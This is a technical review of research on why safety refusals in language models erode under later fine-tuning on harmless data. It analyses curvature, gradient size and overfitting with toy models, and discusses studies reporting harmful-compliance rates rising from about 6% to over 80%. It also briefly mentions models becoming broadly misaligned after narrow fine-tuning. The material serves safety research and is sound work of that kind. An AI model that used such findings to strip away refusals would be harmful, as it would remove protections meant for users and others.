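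One step of plain gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the new data. This raises the old loss by about $\frac12\eta^2\|g\|^2\kappa(g;H)$, where $\kappa(g;H)$ is the curvature of the old loss along $g$. Making the gradient ten times as large therefore raises the old loss as much as making the curvature a hundred times as high. For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, the old loss rises by 0.5 if the gradient has length 1 and the curvature is 100, or if the gradient has length 10 and the curvature is 1.

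A model overfitted on refusals is likely to have a large gradient on normal data. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the score a model gives the correct token, before it converts scores to probabilities, is $p-1$, where $p$ is that token's probability. This is −0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and −0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. A model that refuses everything gives helpful openings a very low probability, so harmless training examples produce large gradients from the first batch. This could make the model fragile even if its minimum on refusal data were flat.

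Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, complicates this argument because it divides a running average of the gradient by a running average of its size. If every gradient were ten times as large, Adam's steps would be almost unchanged. However, the examples that produce large gradients still have the most influence on the direction of the step.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such examples cause forgetting in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*. They looked for tokens in the training answers that had low probability under the model when it confidently predicted a different token. When they left the clearest cases out of the loss, forgetting on general benchmarks nearly disappeared. They then tried a milder method that gives each token less weight the more certain the model's prediction is. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics lowered Qwen3-4B's average score on three general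 benchmarks by 4.6 points, and the milder method lowered it by 1.0. The average mathematics scores were almost equal, at 69.4 and 69.3. Both runs started from the same weights, so the sharpness of the starting point cannot explain the difference.

Diao and colleagues attribute the damage to the very large gradients that these tokens produce, and *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives a similar account. Gradient size is probably only part of the reason. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. The gradient with respect to the scores has a length of 1.39 if the model gives 0.98 to a single other token, and 1.00 if it spreads the remaining 0.99 evenly over 99 tokens. That difference is modest, though it could be greater in the gradient with respect to the weights. Leaving out the conflicting tokens may have helped mainly by changing the direction in which the weights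 moved.

### Distance, direction and forgetting

*MixSD* (2026) compares how well the distance and direction of a weight update predict forgetting. The researchers taught three Qwen3 models invented facts, arithmetic operations and answers to trivia questions, using either standard training answers or answers written partly in the model's own wording. For about 40 checkpoints of each model, they measured the squared distance from the original weights and the relative curvature, which is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions. They correlated each measure with the average drop on five benchmarks.

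| Model | Correlation of forgetting with squared distance | Correlation of forgetting with relative curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.57 |

Direction was the better predictor for every model. In the second-order estimate, however, the rise in loss depends on squared distance times curvature, and this product is a much worse predictor in some of the same data. When the 4B model learned the arithmetic operations from standard answers, its squared distance was 16.6 and its relative curvature 1.14, for a product of 18.9. With mixed answers, the figures were 20.9 and 0.86, for a product of 18.0. The estimate therefore predicts nearly the same damage in both cases, but the average benchmark score fell by 66.0 points with standard answers and 3.4 with mixed answers.

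One possible reason is that *MixSD* measures curvature with the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, which ignores interactions between weights and can differ greatly from the true curvature. Another is that the benchmark scores responded very differently to similar rises in loss. The wrong answers of Qwen3-1.7B after standard training on a larger set of invented facts support this second reason. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 50.7% of its errors contained invented names from the training data, 48.0% were short template answers without reasoning, and only 0.4% were ordinary reasoning mistakes. The model had largely stopped attempting the questions in its usual way, which can happen without a large rise in loss on every token.

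Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that weight changes predicted forgetting only moderately well. They trained a small network on two image tasks, fine-tuned it on one (the new task) in many different ways, and measured how much it forgot of the other (the old task). Weight change scaled by the Fisher matrix of the old task, a close relative of the second-order estimate, explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence between the network's outputs on the new task before and after fine-tuning explained 96%, and in their language models it explained 71%.

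This measure has been less reliable elsewhere. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On one training dataset, a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting, but on another the relationship was often reversed. Each correlation came from only six runs, so these results are weak evidence for or against the measure.

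How far a model moves and how much that movement harms it are also not fully independent. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter models at different learning rates and found that, at the same training loss, the models with higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability. To find out why, they examined one model's first 100 steps. As they lengthened a step, the shift in internal representations grew roughly in proportion, while the improvement on the new data levelled off. At a high learning rate the model therefore drifted further for the same amount of learning. Starting from a later, sharper pretraining checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate. A sharper model may thus forget more partly because each step changes its representations more.

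### How an answer stays the same and then flips

When a model always picks its most likely answer, its refusals can weaken unnoticed and then flip. The one-weight model from the discussion of the Fisher matrix illustrates this. It refuses with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and starts at $w=4.6$, where $p$ is 0.99. In this example, the same weight controls refusals of harmful and harmless prompts, and training uses harmless prompts with helpful answers at a learning rate of 0.5.

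| Training steps | Probability of refusing | Refusal loss | Likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Refuse |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.11 | Refuse |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.58 | Refuse |
| 11 | 0.49 | 0.71 | Comply |

The most likely answer stays the same through the first ten steps, which raise the refusal loss by 0.57, and changes at the eleventh, which raises it by only 0.13. The curvature of the refusal loss is 0.0099 at the start and never exceeds 0.25, so no sharp minimum is involved. The weight moves because the harmless examples have a large gradient.

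The change looks more gradual if the model samples its answers according to their probabilities. It would then comply with 1% of harmful requests at the start, 10% after five steps and 44% after ten. Two researchers could therefore measure very different compliance rates on the same model after ten steps, depending on how they generate its answers.

Many refusals disappear together when they are at similar distances from their thresholds. If every harmful prompt starts at $w=4.6$ and fine-tuning shifts them all equally, they all flip together. If their starting values are instead spread evenly between 0 and 9.2, the same shift flips only half of them. Training that gives every refusal nearly the same high probability could therefore make the later failure more sudden.

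Tight fitting also counteracts fragility by increasing the margin an update must overcome. A refusal with a probability of 0.9999 starts at about $w=9.2$, so overturning it takes about twice as large a shift as overturning one with a probability of 0.99. The overfitted model is more fragile only if its movement or loss increases enough to outweigh this larger margin.

Average loss is a poor measure of how close a model is to a threshold. Suppose the probability of the first token of a 20-token refusal falls from 0.99 to 0.3, and the other tokens' probabilities do not change. The loss on the first token rises by 1.19, which may be enough to change the whole answer, but the average loss over the refusal rises by only 0.06. Conversely, a model that starts refusing in different words can have a much higher loss on the original refusals and still never comply.

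### Where the estimate holds and where it fails

*A Second-Order Perspective on Model Compositionality and Incremental Learning* (2024) notes that fine-tuning may move the weights too far for a second-order approximation of the loss to stay accurate. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023) compares this kind of approximation with the real loss near fine-tuned weights. It reports that fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 1%, and that the approximation was acceptable at that distance.

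Watts and colleagues tested how well the estimate predicts forgetting. They pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 12 to 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned each on computer code at many learning rates. For every run, they calculated $\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ from the actual change in the weights and compared the predicted loss on pretraining text with the observed loss.

The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates, but it increasingly overshot the observed loss as the learning rate rose. It was also less accurate after longer pretraining, when models are most sensitive to fine-tuning, and more accurate for models pretrained with SAM or with a high peak learning rate. Watts and colleagues conclude that the prediction is roughly an upper limit on the loss after fine-tuning. This makes it less useful for comparing models, since a model with a lower limit does not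 necessarily forget less.

The shape of the cross-entropy loss may explain part of the overshoot. If half the answers in a dataset are refusals and half are compliant, and the one-weight model cannot predict which will occur, its loss has a minimum at $w=0$, with a curvature of 0.25. Ordinary text is similar, because several continuations are usually possible. On a dataset that contains only refusals, the loss has no minimum at any finite $w$. The estimate for that dataset, on which the model has reached $w=4.6$, therefore has to include the gradient term.

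| Change in $w$ | Mixed answers: estimated rise | Mixed answers: actual rise | Only refusals: estimated rise | Only refusals: actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| −4.6 | 2.65 | 1.62 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| −8 | 8.00 | 3.31 | 0.39 | 3.42 |

On mixed answers, the estimate is accurate for a small change but too high by a factor of more than two for the largest. The curvature falls as $w$ moves away from zero, and the loss eventually grows in a nearly straight line, which is the same pattern Watts and colleagues observed. On refusals alone, the estimate for the largest change is too low by a factor of almost nine, because the curvature rises from 0.0099 to 0.25 over the course of that change. The upper limit that Watts and colleagues measured on pretraining text may therefore not apply to memorized refusals. Low curvature at the starting weights would not show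 that such refusals can survive a larger update.

Experiments on continued pretraining also suggest that approximating the cross-entropy with a quadratic causes much of the error. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter language model and saved a checkpoint after every tenth of the run. From each checkpoint, they continued training for another tenth with two simplified versions of the loss. The first replaced the network with a linear approximation but kept the cross-entropy. The second replaced the whole loss with a quadratic. They measured how long each version predicted the true fall in loss to within 10%.

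The quadratic version lasted at most 1.9% of the full run when started from checkpoints in the first half of training. When started from the last two checkpoints, it lasted between 5.8% and the maximum of 10%, depending on the batch size. The version that kept the cross-entropy lasted at least as long in 29 of 30 comparisons. For instance, with batches of 64 examples, it lasted 1.0% of the run when started from the halfway point, while the quadratic version failed almost immediately.

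These results are encouraging for the use of local approximations on fully pretrained models, but Meterez and colleagues did not test forgetting directly. They continued training on the same kind of text, whereas fine-tuning on new data may move the weights in directions that pretraining rarely does. They also lowered the learning rate during the run, so the later approximations may have stayed accurate longer partly because the weights were moving more slowly.

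## Whether fitting a narrow dataset tightly makes a minimum sharp

The first premise of the sharp-valley explanation attributes sharpness to both a narrow dataset and a tight fit, but in simple models these have opposite effects on curvature. Similar training examples concentrate the curvature in a few steep directions, while a tighter fit tends to lower it in every direction.

### What a narrow dataset leaves open

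Refusal data that contain only harmful prompts don't specify how the model should answer harmless ones. A model with two weights shows how training on such data affects those answers. The weight $a$ acts on every prompt, and $c$ acts only on harmful ones. The margin $m$, the score for refusing minus the score for complying, is therefore $a+c$ on harmful prompts and $a$ on harmless ones. The model refuses with probability $s(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$.

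Suppose both weights start at zero and the model trains on refusals alone. The two weights receive the same gradient, so they rise together. When the model refuses harmful prompts with probability 0.99, the margin is 4.6 and each weight is 2.3. The model now also refuses harmless prompts with probability 0.91, although it never trained on one. Fine-tuning on harmless prompts with helpful answers then changes only $a$. After 28 steps at a learning rate of 0.5, $a$ falls to −2.3 and the model complies with half of all harmful requests. Much of the refusal came from raising $a$, which affects all prompts, so lowering $a$ to answer harmless prompts also weakens the refusal of harmful ones.

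A model trained on both refusal data and normal data could instead end at $a=-4.6$ and $c=9.2$. It refuses harmful prompts with probability 0.99 and harmless ones with probability 0.01. The same 28 steps of fine-tuning barely change this model, which still refuses harmful prompts with probability 0.99.

This is a good argument for fragility, but it does not involve sharpness. On refusal data, the Hessian's top eigenvalue is 0.02 for both models. The adaptive version is 0.10 for the fragile model and 1.05 for the sturdy one, so by that measure the sturdy model is about ten times as sharp. The models differ in the gradient that harmless examples produce on $a$, which is 0.91 for the fragile model and 0.01 for the sturdy one.

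Real models also learn shared shifts from narrow data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared models' internal activity on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts before and after fine-tuning. The researchers then added a scaled copy of the average difference to the fine-tuned models as the models answered ordinary requests. With this addition, a model that had learned a fondness for cats from training on number sequences was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it began writing about coffee for cat lovers. The shift was present on unrelated inputs and could influence answers. The experiment measured activity inside the models, not the curvature of their loss.

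A related question is whether a model can fit a narrow dataset equally well without changing its behaviour elsewhere. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* examined models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow domain such as insecure code. It tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and domain, and none gave better behaviour outside the domain at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that, at least in that setting, ordinary training tends to reach the broad solution, meaning the one that also changes behaviour outside the domain. The result does not show that the broad solution is sharp, and the broad solution in the two-weight model is not.

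### How confidence lowers the curvature

The main difficulty for the premise comes from the cross-entropy loss. For a single refusal with margin $m$, the loss and its second derivative are

$$L(m)=\ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad L''(m)=s(m)\,\bigl(1-s(m)\bigr)$$

If a new training example has the opposite label, so that the model should comply, its loss is $\ln(1+e^{m})$ and its gradient is $s(m)$.

| Margin $m$ | Probability of refusing | Refusal loss | Curvature of refusal loss | Gradient from a contradicting label |
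|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

At large margins, both the loss and the curvature are close to $e^{-m}$, so training that pushes the loss towards zero also pushes the curvature towards zero. A large margin also makes the loss less sensitive to large perturbations. If random noise with a standard deviation of 5 is added to the margin, the refusal loss rises by 1.43 on average from $m=0$ but only by 0.49 from $m=5$.

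The picture of a valley with ever steeper walls fits squared-error loss better than cross-entropy, because squared error has a constant second derivative with respect to the model's output. Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) proved in *Flatland* that with squared error, the top Hessian eigenvalue of a classifier with $K$ classes cannot fall below $2/K$, which is 0.2 for ten classes. The bias terms in the last layer, constants added to the scores, are enough to produce that much curvature. Cross-entropy, the loss language models train on, has no such lower bound.

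A tightly fitted model can therefore be at a flat minimum and still get a large gradient from new data. However, the gradient from a contradicting label less than doubles between $m=0$ and $m=5$, and the larger margin takes longer to overturn. A model that already answers harmless prompts helpfully, with $m=-5$, gets a gradient of only 0.007 from a harmless example with a helpful answer, about 150 times smaller than at $m=5$. Whether a model also refuses harmless prompts therefore matters more here than how confidently it refuses harmful ones.

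Such contradictions probably explain only part of the forgetting in language models. The milder method that Diao and colleagues tried on Qwen3-4B also reduced Qwen2.5-32B's average drop on general benchmarks from 3.2 points to 1.1. For GLM4-9B, the drop shrank only from 6.0 points to 3.9, so most of that model's forgetting either had another cause or came from contradictions that the method did not suppress.

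### What could make the minimum sharp

The one-margin example treats the margin as if it were itself a weight. In a real network, the margin depends on many weights, and the chain rule gives the Hessian of the refusal loss for one prompt as

$$\nabla^2 L = s(1-s)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top - (1-s)\,\nabla^2 m$$

The vector $\nabla m$ measures how sensitive the margin is to each weight. As the model becomes confident, both $s(1-s)$ and $1-s$ go to zero, so the minimum can become sharper only if the margin's sensitivity grows fast enough to compensate. If training lowers the refusal loss from 0.1 to 0.001, for example, $s(1-s)$ falls 86-fold, and $\nabla m$ has to become more than nine times as long to keep the first term constant.

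Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derived the exact curvature for the final layer of a type of image classifier. If $\phi$ is the vector of features that enters this layer and $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$, then the trace of the layer's Hessian for one example is

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \|\phi\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

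The gradient for the weights of class $j$ is $(p_j-y_j)\,\phi$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Large features therefore increase both the curvature and the gradient from a contradicting label. The same calculation applies to the last layer of a language model, where the scores are also linear in the features. With two possible answers, the sum is 0.5 when they are equally likely and 0.013 when one has probability 0.993. The feature vector would have to become more than six times as long to offset this drop.

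Llama and similar models rescale the features to a standard length, apart from a learned factor, just before computing the scores, so such growth is unlikely in their last layer. The added sensitivity would mostly have to come from earlier layers.

Sharpness is more likely to come from similar features across prompts. Suppose a dataset has 256 refusals, each with a margin of 5 and a $\nabla m$ of length 1. If these gradients all point the same way, the top eigenvalue of the average Hessian is 0.0066, ignoring the term in $\nabla^2 m$. If they are at right angles to one another, the top eigenvalue is 256 times smaller, because each gradient direction affects only one prompt's margin. The trace is 0.0066 in both cases. A narrow dataset can therefore produce much higher curvature in the sharpest direction than a varied one, even when the average curvature is the same.

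A narrow dataset can sharpen a minimum more than a tight fit flattens it. If a model fits 256 unrelated examples only to a probability of 0.9, the top eigenvalue is 0.00035, about a nineteenth of the value for the tightly fitted refusals that share one direction. If the model had fitted those refusals only to a probability of 0.9, their top eigenvalue would have been even higher, at 0.09, so in this example the sharpness comes from the similarity of the refusals, and the tight fit reduces it.

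### Sharpness in trained networks

In experiments with image classifiers, sharpness often rises during training. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) called this progressive sharpening. When they trained a standard network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with extremely small steps, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. With larger steps, it rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and stayed near that value. The final sharpness therefore depends on the learning rate as well as the fit, and lowering the learning rate late in training can let sharpness rise again. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reproduced progressive sharpening in a linear network with one neuron per layer, so the effect does not require a complicated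 architecture.

With cross-entropy loss, however, sharpness usually dropped near the end of training. To find out why, Cohen and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes from cars and tracked the two parts of the curvature separately. The outputs grew more sensitive to the weights throughout training. Once the network classified most images correctly, training could reduce the loss further by scaling up the last layer, which increased the margins. The factor $s(1-s)$ then fell faster than the sensitivity grew, so the top eigenvalue fell too. A tighter fit can therefore raise sharpness for much of training and lower it at the end. A refusal-trained model could be before or after the peak in sharpness, depending on when its training stopped.

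Cohen and colleagues also trained a small network on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Sharpness rose more on larger subsets and less when the task was easy. A few hundred nearly identical refusals make a small, easy dataset, so this result counts against the premise. The evidence is indirect because the networks started from random weights and even the smaller image subsets contained varied labels. A small dataset of similar refusals could still concentrate its curvature in the way described above.

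*Flatness is a False Friend* gives a general reason to expect flattening at very low loss. As the weights grow, the sensitivity of the outputs grows polynomially, while the loss falls exponentially. Suppose the margin is the product of two equal weights. Raising both from 2 to 3 increases the margin from 4 to 9 and the squared length of $\nabla m$ from 8 to 18, but makes $s(1-s)$ 143 times smaller.

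If this reasoning is right, weight decay should make solutions sharper, because it keeps the weights from growing. Diego Granziol tested this prediction in the same paper by training a classifier with no hidden layers on images of handwritten digits. Its loss has no separate valleys, so runs with different weight decay could not end up in different ones. Solutions became sharper as weight decay restrained the fit, with the top eigenvalue rising from 12.26 without weight decay to 14.17 with a small amount and 15.84 with a larger amount. Validation accuracy also rose, from 93.48% to 94.08%.

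Confidence may also explain why curvature at the minimum predicted generalization so badly in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. When they counted only the pairs in which the model with the lower adaptive trace also had smaller outputs, the trace ranked just 1.2% of the ResNet18 pairs and 8.2% of the VGG13 pairs wrongly. Large, confident outputs may make some models look flat, and comparing output sizes may correct for this. But output size could also predict generalization by itself, so these figures do not establish that explanation.

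### Safety training on 256 or 10,000 examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a comparison closer to refusal in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave the chat models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. For the larger set, they paired highly toxic prompts with explicit refusals written by GPT-4o. After this training, none of the models complied with any harmful request on HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark.

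They then fine-tuned each model on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers. They trained all the weights for five passes and averaged the results over two random seeds. The original chat models, which had no extra safety training, went through the same fine-tuning. Before it, their harmful-compliance rates were 6.2% for Llama and 7.3% for Qwen. The table gives the rates afterwards:

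| Model and harmless data | No extra safety training | 256 safety examples | 10,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, Alpaca | 75.4% | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1, Dolly | 66.9% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 63.6% | 72.4% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

The model trained on 256 examples had the highest rate in all four comparisons. It did worse than even the original chat model, although it had started out refusing more reliably. The sharp-valley explanation would predict this result if the smaller dataset produced a sharper minimum.

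The size of the effect is uncertain. Guo and colleagues also report another fine-tuning of the Llama models on 100 random Alpaca examples, where the rates were 83.0% and 63.4% instead of 85.7% and 59.6%. Similar runs can thus differ by three or four points. The 26-point gap for Llama on Alpaca is far larger than that, but the five-point gap for Qwen is only slightly larger.

The comparison also changes several things at once. Both safety-training runs made five passes over their data in batches of 20, so the smaller dataset gave about 65 training steps and the larger one about 2,500. The larger dataset also had more varied prompts. The model trained on it may have survived better because it had learned refusal from more kinds of request, or because the extra steps had given its refusals larger margins. If larger margins were the reason, a tighter fit would have protected the model. Guo and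 colleagues did not report how closely each model fitted its refusals, so it is unclear whether the 256-example model had the tighter fit. Their measurements also do not support the premise that fitting a narrow dataset tightly makes a minimum sharp, since safety training lowered the empirical Fisher on refusal data.

It is also unlikely that the 10,000-example model survived simply because fine-tuning changed it less. On the MMLU test, the Llama model trained on 10,000 safety examples lost 15.9 points after fine-tuning on Alpaca, while the one trained on 256 lost 14.0. For Qwen, the losses were 5.1 and 3.1 points.

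The gap also depended on which harmless examples the researchers chose. In one test on Llama, they fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least matched the gradient of harmful training data. The harmful-compliance rates were almost equal, at 54.2% for the 256-example model and 54.6% for the 10,000-example model. With a different method of choosing low-conflict examples, the 256-example model had the lower rate, at 61.8% against 70.6%, so it was not more fragile under every update. A minimum that is steep in only a few directions could produce this pattern, but so could harmless examples that push the two models in different directions.

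Changing the fine-tuning method had a similar effect. With LoRA, the Llama model trained on 256 examples still did worse, at 24.5% against 11.0%, but the Qwen model trained on 256 examples did better, at 0.1% against 2.5%. The pattern was the same with ASAM, a form of sharpness-aware minimization that scales its perturbations to the size of the weights. The rates were 77.6% against 42.1% for Llama and 18.7% against 24.5% for Qwen.

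A better test would hold the number of training steps constant. Stopping the larger safety-training run after 65 steps would give a model that had seen 1,300 different prompts once each, which could be compared with one that had seen 256 prompts five times each. Measuring both models' loss and curvature on the same held-out refusals would show whether repetition makes the minimum sharper.

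## Sharpness measured on refusal data and on normal data

Three groups of researchers have compared the sharpness of refusal with that of other behaviour, and their conclusions seem to conflict. One group describes refusal as lying in a sharp valley, another as lying in a flat region, and the third as lying in a wide basin. The groups used different models, data and measures:

| Source | Model | Data compared | Measure |
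|---|---|---|---|
| *Attack via Overfitting* | Llama-2-7B | Refusal data and normal data | Plots of the loss along random directions |
| Guo and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 refusals and 100 science questions | Eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters | Harmful requests and tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding | Share of tasks failed after changes to the weights |

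### Loss plots of an overfitted model

*Attack via Overfitting* argues most directly for the sharp-valley explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on refusal data until it overfitted, then plotted the loss as they moved the weights along random directions. They describe the overfitted model's valley as much sharper than that of a model that had not overfitted. Later training on harmless data weakened the overfitted model's refusals.

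The plot is the only evidence of sharpness. The paper gives no top eigenvalue, trace or average rise in loss, so the size of the difference in sharpness between refusal data and normal data is unknown and can't be compared with results from other studies.

It is also unclear what the plot compares. According to the text, it shows an overfitted model and one that is not, but according to the caption, it shows normal data and refusal data. Two models plotted on the same refusal data would support the premise that a tight fit makes a minimum sharp, but one overfitted model plotted on both datasets would not, because a model that refuses everything is not at a minimum of the loss on normal data. The curves could also come from two models, one trained on refusals and one on normal data, each plotted on its own dataset. In that case, the plot could not separate the effect of a tight fit from that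 of the kind of data.

The width of a plot can also decide which valley looks sharper. In the one-weight model from earlier sections, the curvature at the starting point is much lower on refusals that the model predicts with probability 0.99 than on an unpredictable mixture of refusals and compliant answers. The table shows how much the loss rises in each case as the weight moves towards compliance:

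| Distance moved | Rise in loss on mixed answers | Rise in loss on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 6.81 | 10.39 |

The refusal landscape would look much flatter if the plot stopped at a distance of 1, and steeper if it went to 15. The valley in *Attack via Overfitting* could therefore be as steep as the researchers describe without high curvature at the bottom.

The researchers also compared the directions of later updates. They made six versions of the model with different degrees of overfitting, then trained each one further on normal data and, separately, on harmful data. During this training, they tracked the cosine similarity between the two datasets' gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity stayed high for several passes over the data in the most overfitted models and fell earlier in the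 less overfitted ones.

The similarity between the two gradients is useful evidence about why harmless data might disturb refusal, but not about sharpness. A model that refuses everything has to refuse less to fit either dataset, so the two gradients can be similar at either a sharp or a flat minimum.

Cosine similarity also doesn't measure the length of the gradients. In the two-weight example from the previous section, one weight acted on all prompts and the other only on harmful ones. In both the fragile and the sturdy model, the gradient from a helpful answer to a harmless prompt and the gradient from a compliant answer to a harmful prompt have a cosine similarity of 0.71. But the first training step on harmless prompts raises the refusal loss about 90 times as much in the fragile model as in the sturdy one, because the fragile model's gradient on those prompts is about 90 times as long.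 *Attack via Overfitting* argues that overfitting lengthens the gradient on normal data too, but illustrates this with a diagram rather than measurements.

### Fisher measurements on refusals and science questions

Guo and colleagues measured the sharpness of each weight matrix in each layer as the top eigenvalue of its empirical Fisher. For refusal data, they calculated this on 100 harmful prompts from their larger safety-training set, with refusals as the targets. For comparison, they used 100 questions from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions, with the correct answers as the targets.

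They first measured how concentrated the curvature was in the chat model before any extra safety training. For each matrix, they found the 64 largest eigenvalues and calculated how much of their sum came from the largest one and from the largest five. The final row pools the matrices of all layers.

| Layer | Refusals: largest | Science: largest | Refusals: largest five | Science: largest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
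| 29 | 0.626 | 0.143 | 0.756 | 0.397 |
| 30 | 0.718 | 0.223 | 0.846 | 0.473 |
| 31 (last) | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.365 |
| All layers | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.657 | 0.516 |

The curvature was more concentrated on refusals than on science questions, especially in the layers just before the last. The difference was smaller in an estimate of how many directions matter, which was 8 for refusals and 11 for science questions. Each matrix has its own top direction, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven such matrices each, so the figure of 0.491 does not mean that a single direction in the whole model accounts for half the curvature.

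These shares do not show which landscape is sharper. If the eigenvalues added up to 1 for refusals and 10 for science questions, the top eigenvalues would be 0.491 and 2.71. The science landscape would then be more than five times as sharp, even though its top eigenvalue is a smaller share of the total.

Other studies found refusal concentrated in few directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) calculated a Fisher matrix on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, after compressing the gradients with a random projection. In every layer, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. But the researchers did not repeat the measurement on normal data, and concentrated curvature is common in neural networks. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) looked at gradients instead of curvature. In three models, a subspace associated with refusal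 contained 82–89% of the squared length of the gradients from harmful training examples.

One likely reason for the concentration, as described in the previous section, is that refusals resemble one another, whereas answers to science questions differ. If half the squared length of every gradient lay along a shared direction and the other half along unrelated directions, the top direction would account for about half the total, close to the 0.491 that Guo and colleagues measured. The result might therefore reflect the similarity of the target answers more than how the model represents refusal.

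*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) supports this interpretation. The researchers calculated how a training step on refusals would change a model's internal activity for different prompts. The main axis of these changes was almost parallel to their average, as expected if most of the changes pointed the same way. They found that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions. The study measured internal activity rather than weights, so it is only indirect evidence about the Fisher matrix. A better comparison for Guo and colleagues' measurement would use normal data in which all the answers begin alike.

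#### The fall in sharpness after safety training

After training the model on about 10,000 refusals, Guo and colleagues measured sharpness again and found that the top eigenvalue on refusal data had fallen about a hundredfold in most layers. This conflicts with the simple form of the sharp-valley explanation, in which training on refusals should have made the minimum sharper. The model was still fragile, since fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples raised its harmful-compliance rate to 59.6%.

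The true curvature probably fell less than the empirical Fisher, which shrinks faster as a model learns its target answers. When the one-weight model's probability of refusing rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its empirical Fisher falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, a factor of 100, while its true curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.0099, a factor of about nine. The researchers also took their test prompts from the safety-training set, and the fall might be smaller on refusals the model hadn't trained on.

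Even a ninefold fall would be evidence against the idea that this model's refusals were fragile because training had sharpened the loss around them. But the measurement could have missed other steep directions, because it treats each matrix separately and ignores the effect of changing many matrices at once. If each of the 224 matrices had a top eigenvalue of 0.01 and a single shared gradient produced them all, the top eigenvalue for the whole model would be 2.24.

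#### The rise in the last layer after harmless fine-tuning

Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on 100 harmless examples and measured sharpness a third time. They focused on the matrix in each layer that produces the output of the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the last layer, this matrix's sharpness on refusal data rose 11.2-fold, while in the middle layers it fell further. In a model trained on science knowledge and then fine-tuned in the same way, the last-layer matrix's sharpness on science questions rose only about 1.2-fold.

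The researchers argue that this renewed sharpness makes refusal fragile, but the rise could also result from the model's failure to refuse, because they measured it after the model had begun to comply with harmful requests. Such a model assigns refusals a lower probability, so the gradients for the fixed refusal targets are larger. In the one-weight model, lowering the probability of refusing from 0.99 to 0.967 raises the empirical Fisher 11.2-fold, while the true curvature rises only about threefold.

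The smaller rise on science questions fits this alternative. After harmless fine-tuning, the science-trained Llama model still answered 77.4% of the questions correctly, down from 90.9%. It presumably still gave most correct answers a high probability, so their gradients would have stayed small.

The middle layers are harder to explain this way. When a model gives the target answer a lower probability, the output error grows, and backpropagation carries it through every layer. If nothing else had changed, sharpness should have risen throughout the model. Fine-tuning must also have made the middle layers affect the refusal less or the last layer affect it more. Guo and colleagues' activation patching, which copies internal activity from one model into another, also points to the last layer, but it does not measure curvature.

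Measuring last-layer sharpness with the true Fisher after every few steps of fine-tuning would help settle the question. If sharpness rises while the model still refuses with high probability, it could contribute to the later failure to refuse. If it rises only as refusals become less likely, it is probably a symptom. A rise during fine-tuning would still differ from the sharpness in the usual explanation, which must be present before fine-tuning begins.

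### Benchmark scores under weight noise

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term "safety basin" for a region around a model's weights in which the model keeps refusing harmful requests. They moved the weights of four chat models along random directions, scaled to the size of each layer, and tested the altered models on 80 such requests. The models stayed about as safe as before up to some distance, beyond which they almost immediately stopped refusing. Their general ability declined gradually from the start.

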